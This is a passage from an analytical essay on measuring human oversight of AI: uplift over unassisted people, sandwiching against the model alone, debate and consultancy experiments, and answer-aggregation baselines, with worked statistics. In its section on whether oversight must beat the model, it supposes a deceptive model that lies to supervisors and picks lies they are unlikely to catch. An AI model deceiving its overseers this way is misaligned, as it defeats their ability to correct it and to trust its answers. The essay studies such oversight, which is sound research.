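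The before-and-after design is more sensitive because it compares each person with themselves. But Chang and colleagues suspected that a first attempt might change how people used the chatbot, so they also tested people who went straight to it. In that group, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than users of Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The gap was 5 points among people who had already answered alone. Some of that difference may be chance, but people who had committed to an answer could plausibly have been slower to take advice, good or bad.

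A before-and-after measure also gives people a second look at the question, and they might improve just by thinking about it for longer. A third group that answers twice with no help in between would measure this effect. Using separate groups avoids the problem, but the groups have to be comparable, which requires random assignment and more participants.

### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

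The two studies by Parrish and colleagues show how much depends on what the unassisted people can see. In the first, they hired 14 professional writers to argue about QuALITY questions, each reduced to the right answer and a tempting wrong one. For each option, a writer who had read the story wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose up to three short supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side.

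The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds per question. They worked in three conditions: with the story only, with the story and both sides' quotations, or with the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Parrish and colleagues split the results by how they had chosen each question's wrong answer. They chose it because most of the timed readers had picked it, because most people who had read the whole story considered it the best distractor, or for both reasons. About half of the questions met both criteria. The accuracies are in percent.

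| Wrong answer picked because | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It met both criteria | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| It fooled timed readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Full readers found it tempting only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. So the experiment shows a positive uplift if the unassisted people have only the story, and a slightly negative one if they also have the quotations. Without the condition with quotations but no arguments, Parrish and colleagues might have credited the arguments with a benefit that came from the quotations.

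The judges seem to have made little use of the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds when they saw only quotations and 57 when they also saw arguments, although two full-length arguments would take most people more than half a minute to read. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after being misled. Those who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

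Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently and never answered each other. Their follow-up study added a second round in which writers attacked the opposing argument. The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgement, and the study compared quotations alone with quotations plus arguments. It left out the story-only condition because the researchers already knew that quotations helped.

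Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments under either reward rule. After both rounds under the first rule, judges with arguments were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges without them. When the rewards encouraged abstaining, judges were right on 64.7% of questions with arguments and 66.7% without, and their accuracy on the questions they answered was 83% either way.

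These null results are fairly strong evidence about this set-up. The published data from the first study cover about 1,470 questions, so even if all three judges of a question always agreed, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of only about 1.7 points. Since the arguments lowered accuracy by two or three points on average, a true benefit of more than a couple of points is unlikely.

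These results are much weaker evidence about debate in general. The comparison group had the quotations, which are part of what a debater contributes, so the experiment measured only what arguments add to selected evidence. The judges could also look things up in the story, so they did not have to trust anyone. Freelancers wrote the arguments, and an AI trained to win debates might write better or more misleading ones. Parrish and colleagues limit their conclusion to reading comprehension and think debate may still help with highly technical tasks.

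### Debate between stronger models

Four years later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as what the US government did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They weren't allowed to consult outside sources. In the debate condition, they answered, read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. Each person judged only one item.

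In a third condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic, which tested whether a corrected belief carries over. In two experiments on group discussion, participants answered a question, read a debate, and answered again before discussing it, so their first two answers provide further measurements of the same kind.

| Condition | People | Right before, % | Right after, % | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
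|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 18 | 11 |
| Debate, before discussion among people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 18 | 14 |

The starting scores are around 50%, the level expected from guessing, partly because of how Carro and colleagues chose the sample. They first asked participants a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They wanted about half of each group to hold the true belief and half the false one, so they randomly removed some responses from any side that was too large. The false specific statement always fits the false general belief, so people with that belief tend to start with the wrong answer. In the main debate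 condition, 20% of them were right before the debate, compared with 61.7% of those with the true belief.

This balance lets researchers see whether debate corrects mistaken people and whether it misleads people who were right. But it also makes *h* depend partly on the mix of beliefs in the sample, which varied. The consultancy group had 48 people with the true belief and 32 with the false one. Weighting the two beliefs equally changes the group's scores to 49.0% before consultancy and 46.4% after, which is still no gain.

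The 16-point gain in the main debate condition probably overstates the effect. That group happened to start lowest, and the same treatment produced smaller gains, of 11 and 4 points, in the two discussion experiments. Among all 324 people in the three groups, the share answering correctly rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate was followed by 58 people moving to the right answer and 25 moving away from it, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. This is good evidence that debate helped, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

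Even that figure depends on how accurate people are before the debate. In the pooled data, debate corrected 35% of those who began wrong and misled 16% of those who began right. If these rates held for every group, debate would not help people who start at 69% accuracy, and it would make those who start higher less accurate. The rates probably would change, since people who know a subject should be harder to mislead. Still, the uplift for people who start at 48% accuracy is a poor guide to the uplift for people who start at 80%.

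Majority voting makes the gain look larger. Carro and colleagues combined 216 of these participants into groups of three who had read the same debate. Individuals improved by 13.0 points, while the majority vote improved by 19.4, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it lowers a starting score below 50% and raises a final score above 50%.

### The same final score with a different verdict

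People who answered the same question after the debate ended at 57.6%, and people who answered a related one ended at 58.4%. After correcting for multiple tests, Carro and colleagues report that the first result was significant (p = 0.028) and the second was not (p = 1.0).

When people answered the same question twice, Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which, among people whose answer changed, compares the number who moved towards the truth (19) with the number who moved away from it (4). For the related question, the first and second answers concerned different statements, so the researchers tested the final score against the 50% expected from guessing.

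Neither result is significant by that second test. The 53 right answers out of 92 in the main condition would give a p-value of about 0.18 before any correction, and the 52 out of 89 in the related-question condition about 0.14. Comparing changed answers wouldn't have made the related-question result significant either, since 18 people moved from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The main condition had the more favorable result because its participants started nine points lower and few of them were misled. McNemar's test is the appropriate one for uplift, but a supervisor should also want to know whether assisted people do better than chance, which the test against guessing addresses.

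Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. This is possible, but their interval for the difference is wide, running from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The dataset also makes it easy for the benefit to carry over, because in all ten topics the true general belief is that the technology or discovery exists, and the true specific statements fit that belief. If the debate convinced someone that supersonic airliners had flown, that person could then answer other questions about them without learning anything more.

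The choice between before-and-after scores and separate groups also affects the comparison with consultancy. On final scores alone, debate leads by 8.9 points with a standard error of 7.6, which is inconclusive. On the change in each group's score, debate leads by 18.8 points with a standard error of 8.8, which is significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests.

With consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate condition, average confidence rose from 58% to 68% and accuracy also rose. A ranking based on whether people said the help was useful might have put consultancy first.

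### Whether a gain comes from the method or from the facts

An unassisted judge usually has less information than an assisted one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. If only the debaters can see a text, a judge who answers alone learns nothing about it, so almost any contact with the debaters might help. They add that the problem is more general, because it's unclear how to adjust for differences in how much information or intelligence each method gives the judge.

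The first study by Parrish and colleagues illustrates the objection, since quotations helped without any arguments. The objection also applies to Carro and colleagues' debates. In one, the debater on the true side mentions that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Participants couldn't look anything up, and a short encyclopaedia entry might have helped them as much as the debate did.

Access to facts can't be the whole explanation, though. The consultant was the same model and also supplied facts, but people who talked to it didn't improve, presumably because half of them heard only the case for the false statement. In a debate, the judge hears claims from both sides and has to decide which to believe. Making that choice correctly is part of what a supervisor does, even if some of the benefit comes from the claims themselves. Measuring that share of the benefit would require a control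 group that gets the same facts without the debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the unassisted judge becomes a usable baseline with their agent score difference, a measure based on the AI's reward for each answer. Without interaction, an AI gets the most reward by giving the answer the judge already believes. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, only 41% of judges believed the true statement before the debate, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would on average have done better by defending the false one. After the debate, 58% believed the true statement, so the AI would have done better by defending it.

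### What uplift alone can support

An uplift is evidence that a particular kind of help made particular people more accurate than they were under stated conditions. That is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether to give staff a chatbot or assessing whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon, where the question is how much better people do with the model than without it.

Oversight requires more than beating the unassisted human, because anyone who copies the more accurate model's answers will gain *m* minus *h* without checking anything. We would therefore expect a positive uplift from complete deference as well as from good supervision.

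Carro and colleagues' data show how large that gain can be. They also gave their questions to five proprietary models less capable than the debater, without telling them what to believe. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 84% and 93%. Debate raised the pooled human participants' accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%, while copying GPT-4o's first answers would have raised it to about 86%. The comparison is imperfect. The models answered nearly all of the 100 questions, while each person answered one drawn at random from the same set. The researchers balanced the people's beliefs but not the models', and no outside expert had checked the statements. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 35 points or more between the models' and the people's scores before debate.

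## Beating the model alone

Someone who copies every answer from the model gets the model's score, *m*. Luck aside, a human-model pair can score higher only if the person catches some of the model's mistakes. Because sandwiching uses tasks on which the model outperforms the participants, beating *m* is harder than beating the unassisted human's score.

### When overruling the model pays

Take the model's own answer to each question as the starting point. On the share *m* of questions where the model alone is right, the assisted person may still end up with a wrong answer. Let *o* be the share of these right answers that the person overturns. On the remaining questions, a share of 1 − *m*, the model alone is wrong, and *c* is the share of these wrong answers that the person corrects. The pair's accuracy is then

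*t* = *m*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *m*)*c*,

and subtracting *m* gives

*t* − *m* = (1 − *m*)*c* − *m*·*o*.

The pair therefore beats the model when the person fixes more answers than they spoil, which requires

*c*/*o* > *m*/(1 − *m*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, so the bar rises steeply as models improve.

| Model alone, *m* | *c*/*o* must exceed | *c* needed if *o* is 5% | Lead over the model if *c* is 30% and *o* is 5%, in points |
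|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.9 | 10% | +6.9 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 37% | −0.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | −3.3 |

The last column shows the same supervisors as the model improves. They always catch 30% of its mistakes and wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers. They are useful with the weakest model but do harm with the strongest, because it makes few mistakes for them to catch and gives many right answers that they might overrule. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where even a good test can produce mostly false alarms.

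In practice, *c* and *o* would change too. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which lowers *c*, but people may also overrule it less often, which lowers *o*. A researcher therefore can't reuse one model's ratio for another. The simplest way to measure the ratio is to record the model's answer to every question beforehand and count how often people change it.

Published averages give only lower limits on *o* and *c*. If both scores come from comparable questions, *o* is at least 1 − *t*/*m* when the pair scores below the model, and *c* is at least (*t* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) when the pair scores above it.

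### How hard to try with the model

The value of *m* depends on elicitation, the effort researchers put into getting good answers from the model. If they prompt it badly, participants can beat it just by prompting it better. Suppose a model scores 66% with a bare prompt and 80% when it reasons first and votes over several attempts, and people chatting with it reach 75%. The participants appear to succeed only if the researchers use the bare prompt as the baseline, because they score 9 points above it but 5 points below the better method.

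In the 2022 experiment, the participants' remaining lead over the best-of-20 baseline may partly reflect better prompting. That baseline included step-by-step reasoning but did not ask about each option separately. Bowman and colleagues observed that participants' simple strategies, including this one, seemed to make the model argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer in their baseline runs, and they suggested automating them. A script could easily ask four true-or-false questions and reset the conversation after each one.

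A fair baseline gives the model whatever the human-model pair had. If participants could search the web, the model should be able to as well. If they spent eleven turns on a question, the model should get at least as much compute, for instance by answering several times and taking a vote. Researchers should also choose the prompt using separate questions. Trying twenty prompts on the test questions and keeping the best one would use the answer key, which neither the participants nor a real supervisor would have.

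*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes a serious attempt to build a model-alone baseline. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers trained a model to split each sentence into claims, search the web for evidence, select quotations, reason about them and give a rating. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format and took the most common rating. This AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, while people averaged 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. To improve on its ratings by overruling them, people would need to be about seven times as likely to fix a wrong one as to spoil a right one.

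The format of a question can also affect a model's score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Their pooled score was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another. That 6.5-point difference could decide whether a pair appears to beat the model.

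### Teams that beat people but not the AI

The average result for human-AI teams changes from a gain to a loss when the baseline changes from the person alone to whichever party, person or AI, does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their results mostly concern AI systems older than today's chatbots. They measured differences in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*, to combine studies with different scoring systems. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the better party alone.

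This average includes tasks on which people were better than the AI, where teams beat both by 0.46, and tasks on which the AI was better, where teams fell short of it by 0.54. Sandwiching experiments choose tasks of the second kind, on which teams usually do worse than the model alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time, so people needed a *c*/*o* of more than 2.7 on each task to beat it. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at detecting fake hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI at identifying birds, so they must have fixed at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.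 If so, the participants in a sandwiching experiment lack the knowledge that would help them decide when to overrule the model.

The researchers' comparison with "whichever party was better" is slightly harsh, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the baseline. Researchers can avoid this in a sandwiching study by naming the model as the baseline in advance.

The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than 9%, included the AI alone, so we can't tell from the rest whether people improved on the AI's results or made them worse. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction,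 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. The overall result is more believable because it is similar to that of the earlier analysis, which was conducted conventionally.

### Code critics and false alarms

A single accuracy score is not enough for the comparison when a task has more than one kind of error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Its training data came largely from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers had a record of what a good critique should find.

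The researchers then compared critiques written by contractors alone, by the model alone, and by contractors editing the model's critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, so they were less clearly non-experts than most participants in sandwiching experiments. Working alone, they spent around fifty minutes on each example. When editing a model's critique, they often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

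Teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. The teams raised fewer false alarms (invented bugs and trivial complaints) than the model, but more than people alone. The teams therefore beat the model if false alarms matter, but not if the only aim is to find every serious bug.

Jain and colleagues take the result as a failure to exceed the AI's own performance, which seems too harsh. A critic can find more bugs by making more complaints, and McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many CriticGPT made. Across those settings, it found more real problems only by raising more false ones. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than the model did at the same rate of false alarms. Comparing the team with a single setting of the model would have hidden that advantage, or could have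 exaggerated it if the setting was poor.

The code used in the team comparison favoured the people, however, because a human rater had already noticed its bugs during ordinary work on ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot. They also don't know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data. The experiment tested 2024 models, whose mistakes may have been easier to catch than those of current models.

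### The public and medical advice

A large randomised trial has now tested Cotra's original example, in which lay people try to get good medical advice from a model. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

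Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on the course of action and worse on the conditions, so people with this kind of help outperformed neither the models alone nor unassisted people. By the lower limit given earlier, they missed at least 64% of the relevant conditions that the models could have named.

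The loss happened in two stages. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which suggests that people often left out something the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Even when a relevant condition came up, people often didn't include it in their answer, which accounts for more than half of the loss. The models' replies suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were 38.7% correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

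So in a chat experiment, *o* covers both cases where a person rejects the model's right answer and cases where the person never gets the model to produce it. Better judgement would reduce only the first kind.

The comparison also favors the models in some respects. Bean and colleagues counted a response as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. The participants named an average of only 1.33 conditions. The choice of a course of action is a better measure because everyone had to pick one option. The gap on that measure was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant. The researchers added the model-alone tests after registering their plan, to help explain the human results.

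*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a more basic objection to tests that give a model a fully described case. Patients don't arrive with a written summary of the relevant facts, and doctors produce one by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The model alone isn't an alternative for a real patient, because someone has to describe the symptoms to it. Bean and colleagues' participants had the full text and could have passed all of it on, so the comparison is fair within the experiment. It shows how much information the pair lost, but a patient at home couldn't recover all of it by deferring to the model.

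A study that uses only simulated participants can overstate *t*. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' scores on individual scenarios also didn't predict the real participants' scores.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The two communication failures could still persist, since even a more knowledgeable model depends on what the user tells it and what the user does with its answer.

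### Novices, biology and the missing gain

A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and gave people far more time. It mainly tested uplift, meaning whether AI would help amateurs misuse biology. The study gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One condition allowed internet access without AI, and the other added several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

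With the models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some of the scores are shown below, in percent.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) |
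| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |

On the molecular biology test, the novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. On the pathogen test, they matched the average model, but someone choosing a model for a job would presumably pick a better one.

The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interaction is especially valuable on open-ended tasks, but they list this test as one that requires choosing a single answer. There are simpler explanations. They queried the models zero-shot, while the novices could consult several models and search the web, including with a Google research tool. A few participants also found some of the exam's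 questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. A model with the same tools would have been a better comparison.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of the novices with AI tried to verify its output. But greater deference was associated with better performance, which makes sense when the model is much more accurate than its users. Using these scores to train supervisors would teach them to check less.

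Some tasks have no model-alone score because a model can't do them by itself. A chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment, so the unassisted human is the only natural baseline for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory, where access to language models didn't improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, though this is weak evidence because few people in either group finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model.

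### Whether oversight has to pass this test

The reason to require a pair to beat the model is that if *t* is lower than *m*, the person has made the answers worse, and at some expense. This is especially bad if the researchers plan to train the model on those answers, because the answers are less accurate than the model's own.

The main objection is that nobody can trust a possibly deceptive model to grade itself. Researchers know *m* only because they have an answer key. A supervisor without one can't assume that the model's accuracy on ordinary test questions will hold when the model has a reason to lie. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that uplift can be the relevant measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI doesn't share human values.

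OpenTrust is the imaginary method in which a judge believes whatever answer the AI chooses. The judge never corrects or overturns anything, so *c* and *o* are both zero and *t* equals *m*. OpenTrust therefore fails a strict requirement to *beat* the model, but if researchers rank methods by accuracy alone, it will finish above every method whose supervisors spoil more answers than they fix. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. When the AI is that accurate, honest but imperfect supervisors will often score below OpenTrust.

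The earlier supervisors, who fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 5% of right ones, score 91.7% with an honest model that is right 95% of the time, so OpenTrust beats them by 3.3 points. If the model starts lying and gives the right answer only 20% of the time, OpenTrust drops to 20%, while the supervisors score 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 43%. If every question counts equally, checking is the better policy once the chance of facing the lying model exceeds about 12%. That threshold is lower if lies do more harm than honest mistakes.

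This example assumes that people catch lies as often as honest mistakes, but a deceptive model could choose lies that its supervisors are unlikely to spot. In the example, *c* would have to fall to about 1% before checking became worse than trusting the model. But 43% accuracy is already poor, and accuracy would fall quickly towards 20% as *c* fell.

A pair that loses to the model has therefore failed to show that people improve its answers, at least on questions where the model gave its best answer, but the loss doesn't show that the people should be removed. A win doesn't show that they would catch deception either, since they may have fixed only careless errors that the model wasn't hiding. Reporting *c* and *o* separately helps because a method that catches many mistakes but raises many false alarms can have the same *t* as one that leaves every answer alone, and the first may be easier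 to improve.

### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching also requires the experts to be better than the model, a condition that stops holding once models improve enough. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 89.8% for MMLU and 65% for GPQA, and frontier models have now passed both. Sandwiching experiments on these models therefore can't use those benchmarks, however badly the non-experts do.

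Zhang and colleagues' data show the same thing, with experts and models scored on the same tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 31.0% on the pathogen test, compared with 41.1% for the average model, and 32.5% on the molecular biology test, compared with 49.2%. The study is still informative about what a novice can achieve, which is what matters for misuse. As a test of oversight, though, it has no group that could reliably grade the model's work from its own knowledge.

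The answer key may still be good, because it can come from sources more reliable than a typical expert working under time pressure. But mistakes in the key become a serious problem as the model approaches a perfect score. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100, but on three of its five apparent errors the model is right and the key is wrong. A perfect supervisor would fix only the two real errors and so get a *c* of only 40% when scored against the key. A supervisor who changed the three right answers to match the key would get credit for those changes.

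A lead over a more accurate model is also harder to detect. No method can beat a model that is 95% accurate by more than 5 points, so a study needs far more questions. Suppose people fix half of the model's mistakes and spoil 1% of its right answers, which would be excellent supervision. If the model is 66% accurate, people working with it score 16 points higher than the model alone. A study that tests both on the same questions needs about 50 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level. If the model is 95% accurate, the lead is 1.6 points and the study needs about 1,100 questions.

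In the 2022 MMLU experiment, a model that matched the expert estimate would have beaten even the assisted participants' vote by about 12 points. People using such a model would probably have scored higher too, and only a new experiment could show whether they would still have beaten the model alone.

Researchers can restore the ordering by finding harder tasks or by using a weaker model. A weaker model is cheaper and lets them keep a familiar dataset, but its mistakes are probably easier to catch. A value of *c* measured on those mistakes is likely to overstate how well oversight would work on the models that people most need to supervise.

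## Beating a rule that only combines answers

When a person and a model together outperform either one alone, the gain may come from having two sources of answers rather than from their conversation. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the pair with answer aggregation, which combines the person's and the model's separate answers by a fixed rule.

### How the rules work

The simplest rule is a majority vote. It needs at least three voters, because a person and a model who disagree will tie. A confidence-weighted vote breaks such ties by giving more weight to surer voters. Routing uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and a person's answer otherwise. A Bayesian rule picks the option that is most probable given everyone's answers and each voter's past reliability.

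A hypothetical model is confident on half of the questions. It gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest, or 77.5% overall. Unassisted people get 70% right on both halves. A rule that uses the model's answers where it is confident and people's answers elsewhere scores (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%. If people who discuss every question with the model score 81%, they beat unassisted people by 11 points and the model by 3.5, but they score 1.5 points below the rule, which requires no discussion between people and the model.

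The rule's gain comes entirely from the unsure half. If people and the model make mistakes independently, only the person is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of those questions, and only the model is right on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Using the person's answer therefore gains 10 points on that half, or 5 points overall.

A Bayesian rule leads to the same choices in this example. When a question has two equally likely options and the voters' mistakes are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gives a person a weight of 0.85, the unsure model 0.41 and the confident model 2.94. One person therefore outvotes the unsure model, but it takes four who agree to outvote the confident one, because three people's weights add up to 2.54 and four people's to 3.39.

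### When a rule can beat both parties

The example works only if the model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be right and people's mistakes differ from the model's. If the confidence is uninformative and the model is right 77.5% of the time on both halves, routing half the questions to people lowers the score to 73.75%. If the confidence is informative but people struggle with the same questions as the model, scoring 80% on the first half and 60% on the second, routing gives 77.5%, which is no better than the model alone.

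*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a rule combining answers based only on each party's overall accuracy generally can't beat both parties. The paper's own theorem covers yes-or-no questions and any rule, or any person, that accepts an answer when both parties give it. The combined answers beat both parties exactly when, in disagreements, choosing the person's answer over the model's is right more often than wrong, and so is choosing the model's answer over the person's.

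Campagner and colleagues checked it against seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then decided. In three of the studies, the doctors' final decisions were more accurate than both their initial diagnoses and the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and following it every time would have beaten their final decisions. The paper attributes these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But its counts suggest that the doctors in those four studies overruled the AI too often, since they kept their original answer in 74% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 63% of them.

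A rule that only chooses between two answers can't help when both are wrong, but a person who reconsiders might. In the seven studies, doctors gave the right final answer 316 times after both they and the AI had been wrong, but they also gave a wrong one 278 times after both had been right. Reconsidering therefore added only 38 right answers overall in these cases. The doctors were reacting to a piece of advice, though, and a conversation might help people reconsider more successfully.

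The fullest test of a Bayesian rule is in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. In it, 145 people and several image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or oven. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every category. From pictures with known labels, the rule learned how reliable each party's confidence was and how strongly the parties' confidence rose and fell together. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

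Many earlier rules don't account for this correlation. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one that multiplies the model's probabilities by a table of how often people mistake each category for each of the others, on the assumption that people's predictions and the model's are independent. If people and the model tend to be wrong on the same cases, such a rule will produce overconfident predictions.

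On the most distorted pictures, combining a person's and a network's answers without either party's confidence scored 63.6%. The score rose to 68.6% with the people's confidence ratings, 70.7% with the network's probabilities instead, and 72.2% with both. If a sandwiching study doesn't record confidence, its aggregation rule therefore lacks much of the information it could use and is easier to beat.

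Steyvers and colleagues also set a stricter standard than beating one person and one model. They compared a pair made up of one person and one network with a pair of people and a pair of networks, so that each combination had two voters. The mixed pair often beat both, sometimes even when the network was less accurate than the person. But it did so only when the person and the network were about equally accurate, and the theory predicts a limit on the accuracy gap even if their errors are completely unrelated. This is a difficulty for sandwiching, which calls for a model well ahead of the participants. The further ahead the model is, the more likely a second model would be a more useful voter than a person.

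### Routing at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues applied routing to their 1,918 fact-checking questions, on which the AI rater outperformed the human raters. In a talk on scalable oversight, Sophie Bridgers, who led the study with Jain, described the project as a kind of sandwich, with expert fact-checkers above the AI.

The AI's confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that agreed with its final rating. The 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or below went to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. That difference, about 30 sentences, was enough to raise accuracy on the full set by 1.6 points.

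The researchers then tried giving people help with the low-confidence sentences. The most successful help showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. The table gives each method's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. Every human rating is a majority vote. The last three rows come from a later wave of raters, who had more practice.

| Method | Accuracy, % |
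|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7 |
| Unassisted people alone | 80.6 |
| Routing to unassisted people | 89.3 |
| Routing to people shown quotations | 91.3 |
| Later wave, routing to unassisted people | 90.3 |
| Later wave, routing to people shown quotations | 90.5 |
| Later wave, routing to people shown the AI's full report | 88.9 |

(An appendix gives the unassisted people's vote in the first wave as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, without explaining the difference. The AI is ahead either way.)

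The best method beat the AI by 3.6 points. Routing, which involves no interaction, accounted for 1.6 of those points, and the help accounted for the other 2.0. A reader who compared the method only with the AI would have attributed all 3.6 points to the help.

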